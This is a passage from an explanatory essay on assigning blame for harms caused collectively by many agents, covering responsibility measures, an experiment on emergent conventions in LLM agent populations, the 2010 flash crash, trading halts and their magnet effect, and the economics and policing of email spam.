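Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If the ten agents sent their requests in turn, that would be the seventh agent's eleventh request, which takes the total to 101. But the seventh agent did the same as the six before it, so the blame would depend only on the order of arrival. Another part of their definition is more useful here. It places the fault with a later component that had the job of catching a mistake and missed it. For the service, that would be whatever was supposed to limit the traffic.

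Another approach gives each agent a score. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an action's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each scores 1/6. In the ten-agent case, three others would have to stop, leaving 105 requests, before stopping one more would save the service. So k is 3, and each agent scores 1/4.

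From the score, the platform can tell that it would have to stop four agents, which helps it judge how close the service is to safety. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in engineering, where no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high score. For a harm, though, low scores are bad because they mean that removing one or two agents will achieve nothing.

But the score cannot serve as each operator's share of the damages. The ten scores add up to 2.5, so a victim who collected a quarter of the loss from each agent's operator would receive two and a half times the loss. The score also shrinks as the harm grows. A hundred such agents would send 1,500 requests and each would score only 1/94, so a fine proportional to the score would be close to zero when the overload was worst.

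It can also mislead when agents send different numbers of requests. Suppose again that one agent sends 70 requests and nine send 5 each. The large sender scores 1. If each agent sends either all its requests or none, each small sender scores 1/3, because two others would have to stop before its own requests made a difference. That is more than the 1/4 given to agents that sent three times as many requests in the first example. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a related problem and suggest weighting each actor by its contribution, but weighting by requests still gives each small sender 1/3.

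The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, does better. Each agent's share is the fraction of all possible arrival orders in which it tips the service into failure. Ten equal agents get 1/10 each. In the unequal case, the large sender gets 30% and each small sender about 8%. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) prefers this approach because it counts all the groups in which an agent matters, while Chockler and Halpern's score uses only the smallest. The shares add up to 100%, so a court could use them to divide a bill. But they do not establish that anyone did wrong, and the large sender's share might seem too low, since it sent 61% of the requests and stopping it alone would have prevented the failure.

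Blame also depends on knowledge. Chockler and Halpern define it as the degree of responsibility that an actor should have expected, given what it knew beforehand. An agent that thought it was the only user would have no blame, since 15 requests alone are harmless. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) considers fishermen who together exhaust a stock of fish. A fisherman who believes that almost nobody else will hold back has little blame, because holding back alone would not save the fish. If all the fishermen believe this, the stock collapses and none of them has much blame.

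American courts sometimes avoid dividing the loss among wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of them, who may be the only one able to pay. This still requires a wrongdoer, and an agent that sends 15 ordinary requests may not have broken any rule. If the platform first sets a cap of 10 requests, an agent that sends 15 has broken a rule, and the platform can act against it without deciding how much the agent contributed to the failure.

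### A bias that individual agents did not show

The ten agents at least do something an observer can count. In other cases, the cause lies in how agents react to one another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes the naming experiment that Baronchelli later cited as a problem for anyone trying to govern groups of agents.

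In most runs, 24 agents played in randomly chosen pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 if not. Agents could see their own last five rounds but did not know they belonged to a larger group. Populations running on each of four models still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent.

The populations did not settle on every letter equally often. To see whether individual agents already had a favourite, Ashery and colleagues offered agents with no history a choice between Q and M. In 10,000 trials, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Agents on the other three models showed no significant preference either. Yet populations on all four models favoured one of the two letters. With ten letters the evidence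 is more mixed, because individual agents on two of the four models had favourites from the start.

The results for Llama 3.1 show how the bias arose. Agents chose M 48.7% of the time in the second round, again close to even, and 56.3% in the third. Agents that had played M and then Q, failing to match their partner both times, returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. As more agents chose M, it succeeded more often, and success led agents to repeat it. A small initial preference for M is an unlikely explanation, because agents slightly favored Q in the second round.

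So a tester who knew which histories to try could have found the bias by examining one agent. But there are too many histories to try them all. Five remembered rounds allow 1,024 histories with two letters and 10 billion with ten. Running a population and watching where it settles is far easier, and Ashery and colleagues argue that developers should test agents' alignment in groups as well as individually.

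Even after finding the cause, a platform would have no particular agent to remove, because all the agents in a population ran on the same model. It could instead change the model or the rules of the game, such as how much agents remember or what they earn for matching. The experiment did not test either remedy.

In a further experiment, which did have culprits, Ashery and colleagues let a population settle on one letter and then added agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched. The number required ranged from 67% of the population down to 2% (one agent among 48), depending on the model and the letter. Populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any added agents. An agent that always plays the same letter is easy to spot because it never responds to its partners. However, populations tend to keep a letter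 once they have settled on it, so removing the agent after the switch would probably not bring the old letter back.

### Where attribution helps with repairs

Developers can reply that they want attribution in order to fix faulty components, which doesn't require a theory of blame. This is right for many ordinary failures. For the hand-built team in Who&When, all three original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent culprit, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. A developer with limited time would know which agent to improve first. Chen and colleagues likewise found that agents dealing with websites, files and other outside systems caused about half of the failures or more.

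This works because the agents have different jobs, the same faults recur, and one developer can change any agent and rerun the task. It works much less well when the agents are interchangeable or belong to different owners. Even within a single team, some faults lie in the system's design. Chen and colleagues checked only the three steps after a correction, partly because the design would have made many tasks fail anyway.

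A mistaken diagnosis also does less harm when it is used to repair a system than when it is used to punish someone. A developer who improves the wrong agent loses some time and can try again. But if a platform used Liao and colleagues' program to decide which agent's operator to fine, it would fine the wrong operator in roughly 26 to 33 of every 100 failures. Wang and colleagues describe their own method as a diagnostic aid and warn against using it to judge or hold anyone accountable automatically.

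## The 2010 flash crash and trading halts

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss within 15 minutes. No news explained the fall or the recovery. This "flash crash" involved many trading programs from competing firms, which makes it one of the closest precedents for AI agents causing harm together. The exchanges kept far better records than most websites do. The authorities spent years looking for culprits and meanwhile changed the rules for everyone.

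### From a large sale to a five-second pause

The main official account is a September 30, 2010 report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises it. Prices were already falling on the day of the crash because investors feared that a European government would default. Much of the later trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on an exchange run by CME Group. By early afternoon, standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from about $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

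At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect the fund's shareholdings against a fall. The program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The same company had once taken five hours to complete a sale at least this large, partly by hand, but this one took about 20 minutes.

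High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In the roughly 15 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This trading made the fund's program sell faster. For example, a program that targets 9% of trading volume sells 9,000 contracts a minute when the volume is 100,000 a minute. If other traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program sells 18,000 a minute, even though no new buyer has arrived.

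Meanwhile, other buyers were withdrawing, and standing orders to buy E-Minis fell to $58 million, about 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers then began to return, and by 2:55 the price had recovered to its pre-crash level.

The fund's program kept running until 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. The supposed culprit therefore sold faster during the recovery than during the crash. The program may still have set off the fall, but the fall ended without anyone stopping the program.

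The trouble in individual stocks lasted longer. Many firms had programs that shut down automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check for faulty data or news they had missed. One firm doing this has little effect on the market, but when many did it together, some stocks had almost no buyers left. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading when prices moved sharply, but other exchanges did not. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, thought such differences had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

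That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m. Trades within that limit stood, so an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss.

### The search for a culprit

The September report called the fund's sale the main trigger but described no wrongdoing. Investors commonly sell futures to protect their shareholdings, and this sale was unusual mainly for its speed and timing.

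The authorities named a more conventional culprit in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. His program typically placed four to six very large sell orders at once and kept them at least three or four price steps from the best price on offer as the market moved.

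According to a later court order, described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on May 6, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth about $170 to $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

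Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, disputed that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. Using data on every order in the E-Mini market, timed to the millisecond, they tested whether a surplus of orders far from the current price predicted later price changes. They found little or no relationship, and the few effects they could detect were minuscule. They concluded that Sarao's orders were probably not a but-for cause of the crash, and that even if they were, he could not have foreseen it. Their data fitted the regulators' original explanation, a large, fast sale in a nervous market.

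They could not settle the matter because they did not know what the other traders' programs were reacting to. If some programs watched distant orders and withdrew because of them, Sarao's orders might have mattered. Nobody could rerun the afternoon without him to find out. In *Man Facing 380 Years in Jail Probably Didn't Cause the Flash Crash* (Gandel, 2016), Eric Hunsader, a market-data analyst, compared the crash to a cake recipe in which Sarao was "a pinch of salt".

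In November 2016 Sarao admitted the CFTC's allegations and pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. An admission in a settlement is weak evidence about what caused a crash, since defendants have other reasons to settle. The court was also cautious about causation. It found that the spoofing contributed to a surplus of sell orders, and cited the regulators' view that this surplus contributed to a loss of buyers, which contributed to the crash. All of that could be true even if the crash would have happened without Sarao.

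### What the prosecution achieved

The court ordered Sarao to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a penalty of twice that amount, and banned him from trading for life. By Becker's reasoning, having to pay three times the gain deters only people who think their chance of being caught is above one in three. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*. He had already spent four months in a London jail.

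Prosecutors had asked for leniency because Sarao had explained patterns of deceptive trading to them and, they said, had helped substantially in detecting and prosecuting other spoofers. Finding the culprit succeeded against spoofing, which has an identifiable author and breaks a clear rule, but its effect on the risk of another flash crash is much less certain.

Finding a culprit was also slow. The CFTC alleged that Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015, so most of the alleged spoofing took place after the crash.

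### Pauses and price bands

New rules arrived much sooner. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC was still studying the cause, but it was working with the exchanges to prepare trading pauses for individual stocks. The pauses took effect on June 10, 2010 for companies in the S&P 500, and in September for a wider group. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. Traders could no longer avoid a pause by moving to another exchange.

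These pauses begin only after an extreme trade has taken place. From 2013, the "limit up-limit down" rule replaced the single-stock pauses, and it blocks the trade itself. Exchanges refuse trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The original bands were 5% either way for large companies' stocks priced above $3 and 10% for most others above $3, with wider bands for cheaper stocks and at the start and end of the day. If the price stays stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. With a 5% band, a stock that has been trading at $40 cannot suddenly sell for less than $38.

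The bands prevent absurd prices whatever the cause, so regulators did not need to decide between the fund and Sarao. It is harder to show that pauses restore calm. The main evidence from May 6 is that the E-Mini began to recover just after its five-second pause, but the labelling of some trade reports changed at almost the same time. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 had been increasingly delayed since around the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards.

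Traders might therefore have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and say the pause may have been needed before the data could be corrected. The regulators did not think data delays were the primary factor. A committee advising them was satisfied that the pause had worked, but its members warned that five seconds might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

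### A database for tracing trades

Regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of May 6. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades across American stock and options markets, should make such investigations quicker. The SEC approved it in 2016, and its builders have spent more than $500 million on it, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. The 2016 estimate for running it was $55.8 million a year, but PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules, puts the original 2025 budget at more than $248 million and the 2026 budget at about $156 million.

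The database also reduced investors' privacy, because it collected personal details about people who weren't suspected of anything. After a lapse at the SEC involving sensitive case files, the American Securities Association, an industry group, argued that holding such data was a continuing risk (Randall, 2026, in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

The future of the consolidated audit trail is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court struck down its funding plan in July 2025, in a case brought by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group. In January 2026 the SEC allowed the operators to stop collecting many kinds of personal data. In March it let them keep records for less time and process them less, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost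 reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). A critic quoted in FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* predicts that repeated cuts will gradually destroy the system.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and pay for it with money from Congress. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

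The savings may make tracing slower, especially where investigators have to ask brokers who was behind an account. But even a complete database would not have settled the argument about the flash crash. Aldrich and colleagues had the full record of E-Mini orders but did not know how the other programs made decisions. The database also leaves out futures, so it would not have recorded Sarao's E-Mini orders. It is better suited to finding repeated misconduct, such as spoofing in shares, than to dividing the blame for a crash.

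### How a halt can bring itself on

If traders expect the market to close soon, they have a reason to sell first, and their selling brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that the effect can arise without panic, deception or hidden information.

An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explains the reasoning with two groups of investors. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. They can manage the risk as long as they can sell when prices fall, but they cannot sell once the market closes, and a further loss could then leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to clear their debts before the closure by selling shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a price they find attractive.

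Suppose a share would trade at $110 if optimists held all the wealth and at $90 if pessimists did. Without a halt, the price in the model is the harmonic average of the two, weighted by wealth, which is $99 if each group has half. At the moment trading halts, the price has to be $90, however little of the wealth the pessimists have. The optimists know this, so they sell shares to reduce their borrowing as the price approaches the threshold for a halt. Their sales push the price down, make it more volatile and raise the chance of a halt.

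The effect on volatility is larger when there are few pessimists. If they have only a tenth of the wealth, the price without a halt is about $107.60, so it has much further to fall to reach $90. A halt may therefore be most disruptive in a market where almost everyone is optimistic.

The model also implies that regulators who set a threshold using prices from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the market will reach it. Halts still make very large falls within a day less likely, and in the 2024 version investors as a whole can gain or lose from them, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risks or to speculate irrationally.

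### China's four days and Europe's 3,271 interruptions

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, hitting the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it reached both again, and the market closed within 30 minutes of opening, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day, after four trading days.

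Something similar had happened in the United States on October 27, 1997. The American rule then halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 350 points and again at 550 points, which were falls of about 4.5% and 7.1% that day. Trading stopped for 30 minutes at the first threshold, and the index reached the second 24 minutes after trading resumed. American regulators then moved the thresholds further apart, but China later chose almost the same percentages they had abandoned.

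| Rule | First halt | Later halts |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 30 minutes, at about 4.5% | rest of the day, at about 7.1% |
| China, January 2016 | 15 minutes, at 5% | rest of the day, at 7% |
| United States, current rule | 15 minutes, at 7% | 15 minutes, at 13%; rest of the day, at 20% |

The current American thresholds halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and the market did not fall 13% on any of those days. The wider gap probably helped, since traders who came back after the first halt had less reason to fear an imminent closure. But four days is a small sample, and central banks were also taking emergency measures that month.

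Detailed trading records from China support the magnet effect. Xiang and Lu (2023) analysed more than 30 million observations in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets* and found that share prices tended to fall further as the market approached a threshold. The effect was stronger near the threshold that closed the market for the day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts had added to volatility instead of stabilising the market. Both findings are based on only four halts over two days, when investors may have had other reasons to sell.

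European evidence suggests the opposite. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short trading interruptions on two major venues. As prices approached the limit, traders became less aggressive, trading slowed and volatility fell. Falling prices even tended to reverse.

The length of the halt probably explains much of the disagreement. In Chen and colleagues' model, investors sell because a closure would trap them until the end of the trading period. Few would sell at a bad price to avoid being trapped for a few minutes. Xiang and Lu's results fit this explanation, because the same investors reacted more strongly to the longer halt. The scope of the halt may matter too. European-style volatility interruptions usually affect one security, so an investor stuck in one stock can still reduce risk by selling others. A market-wide halt stops those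 sales as well.

Individual investors also dominate the Chinese market, and they may be more inclined to rush. Secrecy is a less promising explanation. Investors can't race to beat a limit they don't know, but Clapham found no magnet effect even where the limits were public.

### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea has recently used two kinds of trading halt many times. A "sidecar" suspends program trading for five minutes. In program trading, computers place orders for whole groups of shares. On the main market, the sidecar starts when index futures have been up or down at least 5% for a full minute, and it applies only to buy orders after a rise or sell orders after a fall. Individuals can still place ordinary orders, and futures trading continues. A circuit breaker stops all share trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall.

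*Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) reports that the main market had 49 sidecars in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. At 9:03 a.m. on November 6, the exchange activated its tenth circuit breaker of the year after American technology shares fell sharply overnight (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

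On July 28 and 29, prices kept falling after a sidecar until they triggered a circuit breaker. Critics quoted in Lee's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) argue that traders hurry to sell before a suspension starts, and that orders build up during it and arrive all at once afterwards. The timing on July 29 only weakly supports this. Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports that the sidecar began at about 10:55 a.m. and the circuit breaker at 12:31 p.m. Hurried selling or a backlog of orders would probably have triggered the second halt much sooner, so it is more likely that the sidecar made little difference either way.

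One reason may be that the sidecar stopped the wrong traders. According to figures published with the news of the circuit breaker, individuals had sold a net 1.37 trillion won (about $943 million) of shares, while institutions and foreign investors, who do most program trading, were net buyers. The sidecar is a compromise between the two responses because it restricts a whole group of traders thought to cause trouble. It achieves little if the selling comes from other traders. The United States had sidecars from 1988 but scrapped them in 1999.

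Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so the number of halts does not show that the rules failed. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that some correction was inevitable after the market overheated. A halt can interrupt a spiral of automated selling, but if investors have decided that shares are worth less, it only delays the fall. The November halt, three minutes after the market opened, seems to have only delayed the fall.

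Hong Kong uses a gentler rule. When the price of a major stock moves too far from its level five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a fixed band. Investors can still sell, so they have less reason to rush, but those who want to trade outside the band have to wait.

### Halts for markets with AI traders

Regulators are now considering whether such rules would work with AI agents. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns that trading models can amplify one another's behaviour and produce outcomes that no single firm can foresee or control. It nevertheless holds firms fully accountable for what their models do. It asks whether market infrastructure is still suited to trading by these models, and whether supervisors need more powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market.

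These positions are compatible if accountability means that a firm must test its models and be able to stop them, but they conflict if a firm must pay for an outcome it could not have foreseen. Aldrich and colleagues objected to blaming Sarao for the crash on the grounds that he could not have foreseen it.

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). If agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they could make a market fall worse. She asked whether markets as a whole need something like a circuit breaker or "kill switch" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether developers could build public policy goals into the agents.

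A halt may be less useful against agents that share a model. In 2010, the firms that had withdrawn could use the time to check their data and decide for themselves whether to return. A thousand copies of one model might all decide to start selling again as soon as the market reopened. A pause would then need to be long enough for people to change the agents' instructions, but longer halts seem to produce a stronger magnet effect. Capable agents could make that effect worse by estimating more precisely when a halt was coming.

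The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of AI agents lead them to herd. The same simulations could compare short and long halts and show whether agents start selling earlier when they know the threshold for a halt.

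## Email spam

Unlike a stock exchange, email has no owner who knows who uses it and can close it for five minutes. Anyone with a connected computer can send messages, often under a false name. Engineers, mail providers, police and banks have been trying to stop spam, or unwanted bulk mail, since the early 1990s. They have tried changing the rules, finding the culprits, and one useful mixture of the two.

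### Why spam pays

A company that advertises by post pays $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, and about 2% of recipients respond. At the lower price, each response costs roughly $12. In 2008, by contrast, sending a million spam emails cost a little under $80. Most of the cost of spam is an externality, because it falls on other people, who have to filter and delete the messages.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how few responses spammers get. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software). Storm's owners sent orders to the infected computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the links in the spam orders that passed through, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The experiment added no spam, because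 the infected computers would have sent the messages anyway.

Over 26 days, these computers tried to send 347,590,389 advertisements for an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them, 10,522 people visited the copied site, and 28 tried to pay. The site then showed an error page, so nobody knows whether all 28 payments would have gone through. The attempted orders totaled $2,731.88, with one order for every 12.4 million attempted messages.

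At $80 per million, sending 12.4 million messages costs about $990, ten times the average order. A spammer who hired a botnet at that price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid little beyond the wages of a few programmers. The experiment covered about 1.5% of the botnet, which suggests total sales of around $7,000 a day. This rough estimate rests on 28 orders, and the researchers warn strongly against applying their response rate to other campaigns.

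Storm also sent messages that tricked people into installing its software. The researchers replaced the software with a harmless program, which 541 people ran. The researchers estimate that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day across the whole botnet.

### Blocking computers, sellers and hosts

Mail servers commonly use blocklists, shared lists of internet addresses that have sent spam. Finding culprits this way can be very fast, whereas American regulators took almost five years to name Sarao. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported back to Storm on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used list. Most of the listed computers were on it before the researchers first saw them receive orders, and half of the other listed computers were added within an hour and a half.

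But the culprits on the blocklist were infected computers, which spammers could replace cheaply. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues give a market price of about $200 per thousand infected computers in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. Blocking one cost a spammer at most about 20 cents. It may have harmed the computer's owner more, since the owner's own mail could be refused too. Many mail domains also had no effective filtering, so a blocked computer could still deliver spam to them.

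Prosecutors have to follow a business that crosses many borders. Levchenko and colleagues traced a Viagra advertisement, delivered by a botnet in October 2010, from the first click to the delivery of the pills. A computer in China directed visitors to a shop on a server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from Chennai in India. An organisation in Russia ran the sales programme. The people who send the spam usually work for such programmes on commission, so arresting one of them leaves the shop open. Authorities have sometimes closed whole operations, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with a large international network in 2008, but they need jurisdiction over the people or assets involved.

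In November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several of the largest botnets. By most estimates, worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, then returned to about its earlier level within five months. The fall was large because many spammers depended on the same company, but spam recovered because the computers in the botnets were still infected and botnet owners could move their control servers to other hosting companies.

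### Charging each message a computation

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed a system-level rule that would require every sender's computer to solve a puzzle before the recipient's program accepted a message. The puzzle should be moderately hard to solve but easy to check, and solving a million of them should take no less computing time per message than solving one.

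In one puzzle, the sender must find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a given prime. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, 6 works, because 36 is 23 plus 13. With a prime about 300 digits long, finding an answer takes about a thousand multiplications or more, but checking it takes only one. The remainder depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a spammer can't reuse an answer.

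*On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, by Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, gives ten seconds of computing per message as an example of a suitable requirement. Someone who sends 20 emails a day would use 200 seconds of computing, while a spammer's computer could send no more than 8,640 messages a day. The 1992 proposal also let people accept mail from regular correspondents without a puzzle, and it let an authority with a secret shortcut charge a fee to solve the puzzles for approved bulk mail.

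Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), tested a simpler scheme in which senders must solve a puzzle for every message, except mail that a mailing list forwards to its subscribers. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day outside such lists, and then calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each computer costs about $1 a day to own and run, and the spammer wants it to earn another $1 a day in profit. If advertisers pay 0.1 cents per message, as they once did, each computer has to send 2,000 messages a day. Spam would therefore be unprofitable only if each puzzle took more than 43 seconds.

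But spammers can also use other people's computers. Spam then amounted to about 47 billion messages a day, or 47,000 for each of a million infected machines. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take nearly six minutes. The owners of the infected machines would pay for this computing instead of the spammer, and they might not notice if the puzzles ran only when the machines were otherwise idle.

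If each puzzle took six minutes, someone who turned on a computer to send 12 emails would wait more than an hour for the last one to go out. Laurie and Clayton checked their limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Only 1.56% sent more than four times the average in a day. But many people send their mail in short bursts, and when they counted messages by the hour, Laurie and Clayton found that the scheme would have inconvenienced 5% to 13% of customers, depending on the limit.

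The later results from Storm weaken the first half of this argument. Laurie and Clayton assumed about three responses per 100,000 messages, roughly 370 times the rate for Storm's pharmacy. At Storm's rate, a computer that cost $1 a day would have to send about 127,000 messages to bring in $1 of sales. A one-second puzzle would limit it to 86,400 messages a day, making the campaign unprofitable. The comparison is rough, partly because filters kept Storm's response rate down. It does not affect the second half of the argument, because a spammer with stolen computers does not pay for the machines that solve the puzzles.

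Laurie and Clayton also left out the exemption for regular correspondents. Adam Back, who invented the puzzle system hashcash, objected that a scheme could require a puzzle only when a sender first contacts someone. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had wanted to test the pure version, and that such changes might alter the calculation but would add many complications.

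Exempting messages to people who already know the sender could allow much harder puzzles. If 54 of a person's 60 daily messages go to such people, only six need a puzzle, and each puzzle can take ten times as much work without increasing the daily total. However, the Storm botnet collected email addresses from the hard drives of infected computers. A botnet that did this could send spam from the owner's computer to the owner's friends, who would accept it without a puzzle.

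### Requiring senders to prove who they are

Mail providers adopted a different entry requirement. The sender's address on an email is just text, so spammers can forge it. Three standards make this harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to reject mail that fails.

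In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google defines bulk senders as those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail service in May 2025, and Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail that November.

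Google reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024. Senders had complied or given up, but the figure does not measure how much less spam people received, because spammers can authenticate their mail too. They only need a domain, and Levchenko and colleagues found many on sale in bulk for less than $1 each.

The rules are more useful for finding the culprit. Authentication lets a provider count complaints against a domain without blaming an innocent company whose address a spammer has forged. The provider can also enforce the complaint limit without investigating who is behind the domain. But a spammer who exceeds the limit can move to a new domain, so the penalty is still small unless new domains have to earn trust slowly.

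### Finding the banks behind the spam

Levchenko and colleagues looked for something spammers could not replace so easily. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and worked out which sales programmes ran the shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. They also made more than 100 purchases to find out who supplied the goods and which banks took the money.

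One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. Closing those domains would have disrupted a lot of spam for a while, but the sellers could have turned to hundreds of other registration companies. Web hosting was even easier to replace. But just three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Few banks would knowingly accept such risky business, and opening a new account took days or weeks.

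The researchers did not buy from every shop, but assumed that all the shops in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this, with two small exceptions. Their figure also covers only three kinds of goods. Spam that steals passwords or spreads malicious software does not need a bank that accepts card payments.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied what happened when companies acted on this weakness. An investigator for a brand makes a test purchase, and the card network identifies the seller's bank. The brand's owner then complains through the network, which can fine the bank if it keeps serving the seller. In nearly all the cases studied, the seller's account went out of use within 30 days of the complaint.

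This is tracing, but the investigator does not have to identify who sent the spam. Closing one account cuts off the income of everyone who advertises for that programme, wherever they are and however many computers they control. If the bank stops accepting such business, several programmes lose their income at once. DnB Nord, a bank in Latvia, closed almost all of these accounts in February 2011.

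Losing an account is also expensive. Payment companies commonly withhold 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. This money works like a deposit, and a seller whose account is closed may lose all of it, which in many cases is more than $1 million.

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes for two years and made 429 successful purchases. For each account that went out of use, they recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

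| Account that went out of use | Number | Next purchase through the same bank | Through a different bank | No further successful purchase |
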